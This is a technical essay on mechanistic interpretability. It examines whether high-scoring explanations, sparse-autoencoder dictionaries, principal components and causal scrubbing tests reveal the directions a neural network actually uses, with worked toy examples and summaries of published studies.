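So far the explanation has had room for error. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the problem needn't disappear gradually as that error shrinks. They study models that compute a vector for the input and another for each possible answer, then turn the dot products into probabilities. Many language models predict the next token this way. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and the vectors of one vary enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates their internal representations. The spanning condition serves the same purpose as requiring S to be invertible. GPT-2 can easily meet the part of the condition that concerns answers, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

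Near-equality guarantees much less. Nielsen and colleagues measure the gap between two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, averaged over the data. However small a gap one allows, some pairs of models within it have representations that aren't even close to linearly related. The construction rearranges the answer vectors, moves the input vectors along with them, and then makes both models more and more confident. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, its probabilities give almost no information about how it arranges the wrong ones, so the two models' probabilities converge while their input vectors stay where they are. Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found some with similarly good performance but substantially different representations.

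These results compare two networks, whereas an explanation describes one, and an existence proof doesn't show how often networks with similar outputs have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter measure of distance under which similar outputs do imply similar representations, and in synthetic experiments wider networks were closer to each other by this measure. So the choice of score matters a lot, and a high average score of the usual kind is much less informative than a perfect one.

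Exact equality of output distributions can also determine some facts about directions without determining the directions themselves. In a language model, for example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, such a property holds either in every next-token predictor with the same output distribution or in none of them. Their proof does not need the earlier spanning requirement.

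### Why not read the weights?

The strongest objection to this argument is that the researcher can inspect the weights directly, so they don't have to infer anything from behaviour. In the three-number example, they can see whether the network has (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, −1), even if S isn't invertible.

For a linear readout, the objection is right that the weights give the reading direction. But they don't give the writing directions, since the weights (1, 1) could serve one feature that writes along (1, 1) or two that write along separate axes. They also don't show whether any natural input moves the activation along the parts of the reading direction that are unused on D. A network uses a direction only if its output is sensitive to that direction and its activations vary along it, and the readout weights can establish only the sensitivity. A weight left over from random initialization can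 look just like one that would matter for a rare input.

Most layers don't feed a linear readout, so there may be no single w to find. For example, if a network outputs the larger of two numbers, w is (1, 0) when the first is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. A ReLU network is linear within each region of inputs that switches on the same neurons, but 20 neurons allow up to about a million on-off patterns, each with its own w. If the network that outputs the larger of two numbers also has a neuron that switches on only when a third number exceeds 5, and this never happens on D, then every w that occurs on D has a zero in the third place. The neuron's weights do reveal the dependence on the third number, so they contain information that behaviour on D lacks, but it is difficult to turn millions of such weights into a statement about directions.

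Knowing all the features wouldn't remove that difficulty. The strength of the connection between an earlier and a later feature can be calculated from the network's weights and the two features' directions. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, these strengths include interference, which is connections that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does, because the features share a limited number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a report in which Olah and colleagues reproduced this effect in toy models. For one feature in a small language model, the real connections and the interference overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues labelled that report low-confidence.

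Keeping only the connections that matter to performance on D can discard real connections along with interference. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread measures the "helpfulness" of a connection by removing it and recording the change in loss. Removing a connection that serves a feature absent from the data would leave the loss unchanged, as removing harmless interference does. Methods that decompose the weights directly may do better, though Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested whether they separate interference from real connections in cases where the answer is known.

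Someone who can test a network on inputs outside D can sometimes find its directions without seeing the weights. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Liu for functions that are sums of terms, each responding to a single direction. Under certain conditions, an algorithm that chooses its own inputs can recover those directions from noisy outputs, even when there are more directions than dimensions. A network with one hidden layer has this form, though a deep network generally doesn't. Still, the result suggests that being restricted to D is a bigger obstacle to finding the directions than lacking access to the weights.

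Even if the researcher extracts a missing direction from the weights, adding it to the explanation doesn't improve the score, because the old and new versions make the same predictions on D. Adding it may even lower the score. Redwood Research has experimented with learning causal scrubbing explanations by gradient descent, with a penalty for each dimension of the residual stream (the running total to which a transformer's layers add) that is included in the explanation as one the model uses. Under such a penalty, including an idle dimension makes the score worse. Redwood also required that an adversary couldn't change the predictions much by restoring parts that were left out of the explanation as unimportant. A dimension that is constant on D can still be left out under this requirement, because restoring it from inputs in D only puts the same constant back.

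ARC's stricter idea of explanation, which derives the behaviour from the weights, would involve more of the weights. But even such a derivation can replace a quantity that doesn't vary on D with its average, as it could with the decision that never changes during training. One could also score explanations on how completely they account for the weights, or on inputs outside D. An explanation that scored well might then reveal the directions, but this would be because of the new requirement, not because it explained the variance on D.

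### What an explanation has to include

The same arithmetic also limits what an explanation can leave out. Suppose an explanation predicts the output from a part of the activation that is independent of whether a feature is active. If the feature is active with probability p and shifts the output by a, the explanation leaves at least p(1 − p)a² of the variance unexplained. With p = 0.5, a = 1 and a total variance of 1, that is a quarter of the variance, so the explanation can score at most 75%. To reach 99.9%, it has to use some part of the activation that carries information about the feature.

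In the linear case, the explanation must also be fairly precise. Along a direction with variance 1, a 99.9% explanation can be wrong about w by at most 0.03, compared with 3.2 along the direction with variance 0.0001. Any explanation that predicts the output from activations must therefore include information that varies and matters on D. In this sense, the "sometimes" in Greenblatt's claim is right.

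How much the explanation reveals still depends on its form. An explanation that keeps the entire layer scores 100% but doesn't show which directions the network uses. A penalty like Redwood's is useful because the explanation must then include only part of the layer. Which part it includes is informative only if the layer stores the information in one place. If the layer holds two copies, a compact explanation will include one of them, and it may not be the one the network uses.

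## Are the directions with the most variance the ones the model uses?

Many interpretability methods look for features in a layer's activations without trying to explain the network's output. They take a large sample of activations, find directions such that a few of them are enough to reproduce each activation, and treat those directions as candidate features. This reveals what the network uses only if the directions that describe its activations well are also the ones its later layers use. In small examples the two sets of directions can be completely different, and experiments on trained networks have found that they differ at least partly.

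### What a reconstruction score rewards

The simplest of these methods is principal component analysis (PCA), which starts from the covariance matrix S of the activations. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀSu, and the first principal component is the u that makes this largest. The second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. The first k components reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error possible with k directions. But the components are always perpendicular and never outnumber the layer's dimensions, so PCA can't represent features in superposition.

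A sparse autoencoder encodes an activation h as a list of strengths z = ReLU(Uh + b), usually much longer than h, and decodes that list into a reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and each entry of z is called a latent. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the active latents. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths instead of using the penalty.

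Neither method takes the rest of the network into account. Suppose the later layers compute w·h, and a reconstruction ĥ has error e = h − ĥ. The score depends on the squared length of e, but the output changes by w·e, so a reconstruction can score very well without preserving the output. In the earlier two-number example, an account explained 90% of the activation variance but none of the output variance.

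Variance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If you multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network gives the same output on every input, but the neuron's variance is 100 times larger. That could be enough to move it from the last principal component to the first. Weight decay discourages extreme scales by balancing the sizes of the weights, but this doesn't make a neuron's variance match its importance.

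### High variance with no effect

A network with four neurons shows how much a direction's variance can differ from the network's use of it. The network approximates x² for x between −1 and 1. Its neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − ½) and ReLU(−x − ½), and its output is their sum with weights ½, ½, 1 and 1. The output equals x² at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and is linear between these points.

If x is equally likely to take any value in the range, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the activation variance. It rises with the two neurons that respond to positive x and falls with the two that respond to negative x. Since the output weights treat both sides alike, moving the activation along this component doesn't change the output. The second component accounts for only 22% of the activation variance but predicts 98% of the output variance. It still lies 36 degrees from the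 direction that the output weights read. PCA ranks components by activation variance, so its results don't show that only the second of these two affects the output.

Critics of activation-only methods make the same point with ten neurons that together compute x². The output weights read only one direction, but the activations also vary along directions at right angles to it, as a by-product of the calculation. In a network this small, anyone can find the right direction by looking at the output weights, so the critics imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results into a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions. The functions have to share neurons, so their ten-dimensional subspaces overlap.

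They expect a dictionary trained on this layer to find directions that cluster around each function's subspace but almost never match the direction that later layers read. The directions would still look meaningful to someone inspecting the inputs that activate them most, because each would respond mainly to one function's inputs. One objection to this prediction is that the latents for these directions would at least fire when the network needs x², so a researcher could find x² itself further downstream. The objector also tentatively doubted that such artefacts overwhelm dictionaries in practice.

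### Patterns that come from the data

Activations also inherit patterns from the inputs, whether or not the network uses them. For example, suppose a layer holds two numbers, x and y, and the output is x + y. In the data, the points (x, y) are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary of twelve directions, spaced 30 degrees apart, can reconstruct each point from its nearest direction alone and explain about 98% of the activation variance. Each direction's latent has a clear meaning, since it is active on one arc of the circle. But the circle comes from the data, and the network would compute x + y the same way if the points filled a square. The output depends only on the direction at 45 degrees, which is halfway between two of the twelve.

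Real data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to exploit, so a dictionary may capture many that the network ignores. One way to check is to train dictionaries on networks that haven't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model:

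- the original weights before any training
- weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- weights redrawn in the same way, but with the trained word embeddings kept

As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, mostly with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. For 100 latents from each dictionary, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other examples also activated the latent. A latent got a high interpretability score if these judgements were accurate.

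In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other than to the control in the share of activation variance explained. So a good reconstruction or an easily described latent is not, on its own, evidence that the dictionary has found something the network learned.

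The dictionaries differed in ways that these scores don't capture. In the random models, latents tended to fire on one word or a few, and this didn't change with depth. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular words in later layers, as expected if the network were building more abstract features. Heap and colleagues think some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify the sparse structure of language, but they leave the cause open.

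Random networks don't always score so well. In the smallest Pythia models, the gap in interpretability scores between trained and random networks was wider, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. The gap is also wide in chess, where researchers know the exact board position. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries for a trained chess model scored 0.85 at rebuilding the board, against 0.01 for dictionaries from a random model. Simple linear probes, trained with labels to read the board from the trained model's activations, scored 0.98, so the dictionaries had found learned information, but less than the activations contained. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is different because its meaningful concepts tend to be rare, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be.

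Another control keeps the trained network but randomises part of the autoencoder. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze an autoencoder's encoder or decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether one latent can identify a given concept. These scores therefore depend very little on how good the directions are. But the partly random autoencoders still learned from the data, so the result doesn't show that ordinary ones are no better than chance.

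### Several dictionaries for the same activations

A dictionary can describe information the network uses but divide it up differently from the network. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary that matches this has four directions, for blue, red, square and circle, with two active on each input. But an autoencoder can instead learn one direction for each combination, with only one active on each input.

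Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the colour and shape vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length 1.41. A penalty on the total strength of the latents (leaving out the constant offset c) is then 2 for the separate dictionary and 1.41 for the combined one. A penalty on the number of active latents is also lower for the combined dictionary, which has one active latent instead of two. The combined dictionary therefore scores better at any positive penalty weight, because it is sparser and reconstructs equally well.

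Sparse autoencoders don't always favour combinations. If three properties from one group and three from another are active at once, a dictionary of pairs needs nine active latents and a dictionary of separate properties needs only six, so training should find the separate properties. But the network's features depend on what later layers use, and those layers may use the pairs. In both examples, the statistics of the activations determine which dictionary training finds, regardless of what later layers use.

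The same ambiguity affects quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a layer's activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, and the network approximates the curve with 100 directions, spaced closely where its later calculations must be precise. An autoencoder with 500 latents will instead space its directions according to the distribution of the activations, so most directions in one set may have no close match in the other.

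There is some evidence that sparsity distorts dictionaries of real models in this way. A specific latent sometimes takes over from a general one, which then fails to fire on inputs where it should. Shi and colleagues describe the Matryoshka autoencoder, which favours general latents by making smaller parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on their own. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with features for the first letter of a word, it reduced a measure of this takeover from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but explained two percentage points less of the activation variance. Someone choosing between the dictionaries by reconstruction score would therefore have picked the one with more of this distortion. However, the Matryoshka design did no better than the others on board-game models, and it assumes a hierarchy of features that the network may not have.

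### Equal roles, unequal variance

Testing whether trained networks give more variance to the features they use more requires features whose roles are known. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to compute two features from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The features were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the network learned both perfectly on held-out data. The two features therefore played the same role once computed.

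Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activations from each feature's value and measured how much of the variance each feature explained. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. The hard feature was present in later components, and the network output it just as accurately, but someone who looked only at the plot might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

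Learning order explains part of the gap. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The rest may come from how networks compute hard features. For example, a network can use various intermediate results to work out whether an odd number of inputs are on, and regression on the final answer misses the variance in those results. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with every possible pattern of the relevant inputs. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together, but disappeared when it learned the hard one first.

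They found similar biases in other architectures, such as transformers, where features that the model had to output earlier in a sequence tended to take up more variance. However, the architecture, optimiser and task interacted, and sometimes reversed the bias. In some cases they also confirmed that the representations affected the outputs as expected, so the network was using both the high-variance and the low-variance feature. In the four-neuron example, by contrast, the direction with the most variance had no effect.

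A language model may contain a closer match to that example. Shi and colleagues describe a case study in which Braun and colleagues examined the direction with the highest variance at one site. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations used only two. When the experimenters replaced the component along the direction with values from other inputs, the model's output barely changed. The test left out the first token of each text, so the direction may still matter there.

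### Small components with large effects

One can also start from the opposite end, by finding directions that affect the output and then measuring how much variance they hold. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this for Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry measures how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly, either at the same token or at an earlier one. They averaged these matrices over positions in 1,000 prompts:

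J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

The model has a matrix that converts a final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying that matrix by J gives one direction per token in the earlier layer. Moving the activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later in the text. Averaging over contexts is meant to pick out words the model is generally ready to say, rather than the effect of an activation in one context. A direction with high variance and no effect has a derivative of zero, so it contributes nothing. But if a direction raises a word's score in half of contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is also zero, so the lens can miss directions that the model uses.

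There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors may span the whole space, in which case any activation could be written as a weighted sum of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors, typically up to 25, with no negative coefficients. After subtracting the variance that an equal number of random directions could explain, these sums accounted for at most 10% of the activation variance.

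To test how much this small part matters, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept by taking the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's squared length, so it points about 75 degrees away from the full vector.

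Next they swapped the concept the model had chosen for another from the same category, using changes of equal size. Swapping the lens parts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in 5%, and this effect disappeared when they held the relevant lens components at their original values. Equal-sized changes could have understated the remainder's role, since it is nearly four times as long as the lens part in the model. But in a related experiment, where they added a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything, adding the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

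Some of this result follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words and the test measures which word the model outputs. Questions with a hidden intermediate step are a better test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without outputting the word "spider". Swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

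For 90 questions of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over other prompts that implied it. The lens part explained roughly 10 to 15% of these vectors' variance. Swapping the lens part for that of a new concept produced the matching answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. With the relevant lens components held fixed, swapping the remainder produced the matching answer in 6% of trials. The remainder therefore affects the answer mostly because later layers convert it into the lens directions.

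The model also uses some of the other 90% or more of the variance. When it had to continue a passage with line breaks at a regular width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no number appeared among the top lens readings. The line breaks didn't move when the experimenters swapped the lens directions for numbers in the forties with the lens directions for numbers in the sixties. When they asked for the length of a line instead, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model must therefore hold information about line length outside the lens directions and use it to break lines. "The direction for line length" could refer to different directions in the two tasks.

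Because the lens finds directions tied to single words, the small share of the variance they account for is not an estimate of how much of the activation the model uses. Shi and colleagues add that the models are proprietary, that Anthropic published the work itself, and that they know of no replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model. Success would be stronger evidence for the method than for the percentages.

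No one yet knows how often a direction's variance fails to match how much the model uses it. Lampinen and colleagues designed tasks in which the features had equal roles, the 593 latents come from a single case study, and Gurnee and colleagues chose directions for their effects. Estimating the frequency would require sampling directions without regard to variance or use, then measuring both for each one. There is some reason to expect the two to be related. If the output is w·h, a principal component u with variance s contributes s(w·u)² to the output variance. Ranking directions by variance therefore goes badly wrong only when the output's sensitivity to them, (w·u)², varies enough to outweigh the differences in variance.

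### Could interventions sort the features out?

Some researchers accept most of these examples but think the problem is manageable. One can find candidate directions from activations alone, then change the activation along each candidate and discard those for which the output stays the same. In the four-neuron network, this would eliminate the first principal component.

The critics reply that an effect on the output doesn't identify the right direction, because a direction close to it also has an effect. In the same network, moving along the second principal component has 81% of the effect of moving the same distance along the true reading direction. A researcher can't tell from this effect that the direction is 36 degrees off without already knowing exactly what the correct feature should do. Some intervention benchmarks barely distinguish ordinary dictionaries from partly random ones.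 On a test of editing facts, the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72, according to Shi and colleagues. But dictionaries with random directions did much worse than trained ones on a different test, which allows only a few edits to control how a model completes a particular kind of sentence.

An autoencoder can also find the right direction but fail to show when the network is using it. In a toy experiment by Bal, which Shi and colleagues review, 22 dictionary directions closely matched true features. Two of the corresponding latents never activated when their feature was present in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 never did in a deliberately degraded one. Switching off an inactive latent has no effect, so someone testing the network this way would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use those features.

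Another defence is that a dictionary can be useful without matching the network's own divisions. Networks don't compute in English words, so any account of them is a translation. If every red thing is either a red square or a red circle, a dictionary with a latent for each but none for red still gives the effect of red, which is the sum of the two latents' effects. Both this dictionary and one with a latent for red can show whether the model represents colour at all.

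The critics answer that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which represent every activation with no error. One could also recover the network's features from neurons by studying how later layers combine them, but the dictionary was supposed to do that. The defenders' best response is that a person can understand "red square" but usually can't understand a list of neuron values. The critics concede that their examples don't prove the approach will fail, but argue that a decomposition needs information about what the network does with its activations. End-to-end dictionaries and transcoders try to provide this information.

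The choice of dictionary matters most for inputs unlike those in D. Suppose D contains blue squares, red squares and blue circles but no red circles. A dictionary with one latent for each of these three combinations reconstructs D perfectly. A network that reads colour and shape separately handles a red circle normally, but no sum of the three latents with positive strengths can reproduce its activation. The error of the closest sum has half the squared length of the activation. A dictionary with separate directions for red, blue, square and circle reconstructs the activation exactly, though on D it reconstructs no better than the first dictionary and uses twice as many latents per input.

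## How does causal scrubbing test a direction, and why does it not supply one?

Greenblatt mentioned causal scrubbing when he doubted that anyone could extract directions from an explanation. Unlike a reconstruction score, causal scrubbing tests whether a network uses a direction. But a researcher has to propose the direction first, and quite different proposals can get the same score.

### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

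The method applies to any behaviour that one can express as an average over D, such as the network's average loss. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis about such a behaviour has three parts:

- a graph G of the network's calculations, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result to the next one
- a smaller graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes are calculations that a person can understand
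- a mapping that matches each node of I with a different node of G and preserves the arrows between them

The researcher can draw G in any way that gives the right output on every input in D, for instance by splitting one calculation into a sum of several. If a node of G has no match in I, the researcher is claiming that the node doesn't matter for this behaviour.

Suppose the input is three numbers, and the network should answer whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The researcher thinks node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, a final node combines the two answers, and node C is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should do just as well as its activation on (5, 6, 7), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Causal scrubbing makes as many swaps of this kind as it can in a single run:

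1. Draw a random input x from D as the reference.
2. Start at the output node of G and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If the feeding node and its arrow have a match in I, draw a new input at random from those that give the matching node of I the same value as the reference does. Then go through the nodes that feed into this one in the same way, with the new input as the reference.
4. If there is no match, use the feeding node's activation on a random input from D.
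5. On reaching the input node, pass on the current reference.
6. Calculate the output from the activations collected this way, and score it against the label of the original x.

The experimenter repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss. In the example, x might be (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes. The final node could take (8, 0, 4) as its reference, since the answer there is also yes. Node A could take its first number from (6, 1, 2), because 6 and 8 are both greater than 3, and node B could take its second number from (1, 2, 9), because neither 2 nor 0 is. Node C gets a random input. If the researcher is right, the final node receives one yes and one no, as it would for (8, 0, 4), and the network still outputs yes. In one of Redwood's tests, a single output combined up to 51 different inputs.

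Causal scrubbing takes replacement activations from other inputs because it tests the claim that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network could work without it. Setting the component to zero or to its average would also change the network in other ways. A resampled activation keeps the component's usual distribution and breaks only its connection with the right answer.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, a general theory of such tests, that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network but uses the interpretation only to choose the inputs. It never changes a value in the interpretation to see whether the network's output changes to match. It therefore makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, and does not penalise a hypothesis for keeping more of the network than necessary. When a commenter on Redwood's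 post asked whether one could also make changes that should alter the behaviour, the reply was that such changes might push the network so far from its normal activations that a correct hypothesis would fail.

### What the score measures

Redwood's usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_network).

Here L_network is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_shuffled is the loss when the experimenter pairs each of the network's outputs with the label of a random input. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to L_shuffled. It can be negative or exceed 100%. The post's *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* cautions that the percentage means little as a fraction and mainly helps to compare hypotheses.

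Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like (()), or unbalanced, like)(. The researchers had already studied this network by hand and had three claims about its attention heads, the components that move information between positions:

- Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and the third checks that the nesting depth is never negative.
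- The first two heads depend on an earlier head, which calculates the proportion of opening parentheses and writes it along a particular direction.
- The third head depends on the nesting depth at every position in the string.

The first two claims together recovered 88% of the loss, the first and third recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. More specific hypotheses usually score lower because they allow more swaps, each of which could expose a mistake.

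It is hard to say whether 72% is good. The network's own loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss was 4.30, so 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would give a loss of only 0.57. That doesn't make the hypothesis worthless, because the network is so confident that each error introduced by scrubbing adds a lot to the loss. But one of the method's authors later admitted being wrong to think these numbers were easy to interpret.

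### Testing a direction

To test a direction u, the researcher rewrites the activation h as its projection on u plus a remainder:

h = (u·h)u + [h − (u·h)u].

The two terms always add up to h, so the rewritten network computes exactly what the original did. The researcher then claims that only the projection matters. In the simplest version, causal scrubbing keeps the projection from the original input and takes the remainder from another input in D.

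For example, let f and g be independent features that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activation is h = (f, g), and the network outputs f, which is also the correct label. Someone proposes the direction u = (cos θ, sin θ), which is at an angle θ to the first axis. The component along u is f cos θ + g sin θ, and the component at right angles to it is r = −f sin θ + g cos θ. In terms of these two components, the output is

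f = (f cos θ + g sin θ) cos θ − r sin θ.

Scrubbing replaces r with r′, its value on another input, which changes the output by (r − r′) sin θ. Since r and r′ are independent and each has variance 1, the mean squared error is 2 sin²θ. If we shuffle the outputs, the mean squared error is E[(f − f′)²] = 2. The network's own loss is zero, so the share recovered is

(2 − 2 sin²θ) / 2 = cos²θ.

The right direction scores 100%, a direction 10 degrees away scores 97%, one 30 degrees away scores 75%, and one at right angles scores 0%. Because the score falls slowly at first, a high score can hide a sizeable error. One of the method's developers suggested that a score like 95% would have made an explanation seem basically correct, but here a direction 13 degrees off scores 95%. Getting within 1 degree requires a score of at least 99.97%. Always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of 1, so a direction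 more than 45 degrees away does worse than a network that ignores its input.

A direction can score badly even if the component along it contains all the information about f. At 30 degrees, the component is about 1.37 or 0.37 when f is +1, and −0.37 or −1.37 when f is −1, so a probe could get f right every time by checking the component's sign. The network instead uses the first number, which depends partly on the remainder, so scrubbing does damage and the direction scores 75%. This sensitivity to what the network uses gives causal scrubbing an advantage over methods that only measure what information an activation contains.

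The test can also include a claim about what the component represents. If the researcher claims that it represents f, the algorithm may replace it with the component from any input with the same value of f. In this example the mean squared error is still 2 sin²θ, so the score doesn't change. If the researcher claims instead that it represents g, the error is 2 and the score is 0% at every angle.

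Splitting activations this way and recombining the parts can create an activation that the network never produces on D, a problem resampling was supposed to avoid. At 45 degrees, for example, the projection of (1, 1) is (1, 1) and the remainder of (−1, 1) is (−1, 1), which add up to (0, 2). With a linear output, this adds no error beyond what was already counted. But a later layer with thresholds might respond to (0, 2) in a way it never normally does, and the score would then partly reflect that response.

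### Reading directions and writing directions

When the output is linear, the test favours the direction the network reads. Let the output be w·h, and let q be the part of w at right angles to the proposed direction u. If the network's outputs match the labels, the share recovered is

1 − qᵀSq / wᵀSw,

where S is again the covariance matrix of the activations on D. If u points along w, then q is zero and the score is 100%, whatever directions the features write along.

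In the earlier example, the network wrote feature A along (1, 0) and feature B along (−0.71, 0.71), and recovered A by reading along (0.71, 0.71). If each feature is independently +1 or −1, the reading direction scores 100%. A's writing direction scores only 50%, because the second number of the activation contains the correction for B, and resampling that number removes it. A is still written along (1, 0) despite the lower score.

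Redwood's researchers also tested a direction in their trained parenthesis network. They wrote the early head's output as a prediction plus a remainder. The prediction moved along one direction, depending only on the proportion of opening parentheses. Resampling the remainder left the score at 88%, the same as when they made no claim about the direction, so the remainder seems to contribute little. But resampling the head's whole output still gave 84%. Only four percentage points of the score depended on the head, so the 88% alone is much weaker evidence for the direction than it looks.

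### What the method can rule out

Causal scrubbing is most useful for rejecting a direction that merely correlates with the one the network uses. In the example with f and g, suppose g now equals f on 90% of inputs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A probe that reads g would predict the output correctly 90% of the time. But if someone proposes g's direction, (0, 1), scrubbing keeps g and replaces the first number with its value from another input. The network's output is then unrelated to the original f, and the score is 0%.

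For directions in between, correlation makes the test more lenient. The share recovered becomes 1 − sin²θ(1 − ρ sin 2θ), where ρ is the correlation between f and g:

| Angle from the direction the network reads | g independent of f | g equals f on 90% of inputs | g always equals f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 30° | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| 45° | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 60° | 25% | 77% | 90% |
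| 90° | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When f and g have a correlation of 0.8, a direction 60 degrees from f's and closer to g's still scores 77%. This is because the remainder varies less when the two features usually agree, so resampling it does less damage.

Even when g always equals f on D, g's direction scores 0%, because resampling separates two numbers that otherwise always match. So the method can show which of two places the network reads from, even if their contents are identical on D, but it can't show what those contents represent. In the earlier example of the ambulances whose lights always flash, scrubbing could show that the network reads the first number, but not whether that number represents the vehicle or the lights. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation, since two perfectly correlated features divide the inputs into the same groups and so allow the same swaps.

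Causal scrubbing also ranks hypotheses sensibly in some cases where the correct one is known. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that adds four digits in a particular order and tested 24 hypotheses, one for every ordering of the digits. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of zero, against 68.2 for random labels. Swapping the two digits that the graph adds first did not change the loss, because their sum is the same in either order. Hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses.

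### Why the direction has to come from somewhere else

None of these tests produced a direction. In the example with f and g, someone chose θ and the algorithm returned a number. In the parenthesis network, the researchers found the direction by analysing how the early head responds to opening and closing parentheses, which push its output in nearly opposite directions. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix states that the method is "not intended to generate mechanistic interpretations" but to check whether a given interpretation is faithful.

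Redwood's study of induction heads shows how much causal scrubbing leaves to people. An induction head helps a language model continue repeated text. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier on, the head looks back from a later "Durs" to that "ley" and predicts it again. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests on a two-layer model in which two heads do this. The model's loss was 0.160 on text where induction was likely to help, and 0.213 when the two heads received a different text. A hypothesis's score here is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

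The standard account of an induction head involves three kinds of input: queries and keys, which determine where the head looks, and values, which determine what it copies. Testing the account's claims about these separately recovered 51% for the queries, 79% for the keys and 90% for the values, but testing all three together recovered only 35%. The researchers then allowed for the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads (62%), let the heads compare the last three tokens instead of one (76%), and restored the full behaviour of four first-layer heads (91%). A final version was more specific about three of those four heads and recovered 86%. It rewrote each head's output in the same way as the test of a direction, splitting it into what it would be if the head looked only at the current token, plus a remainder.

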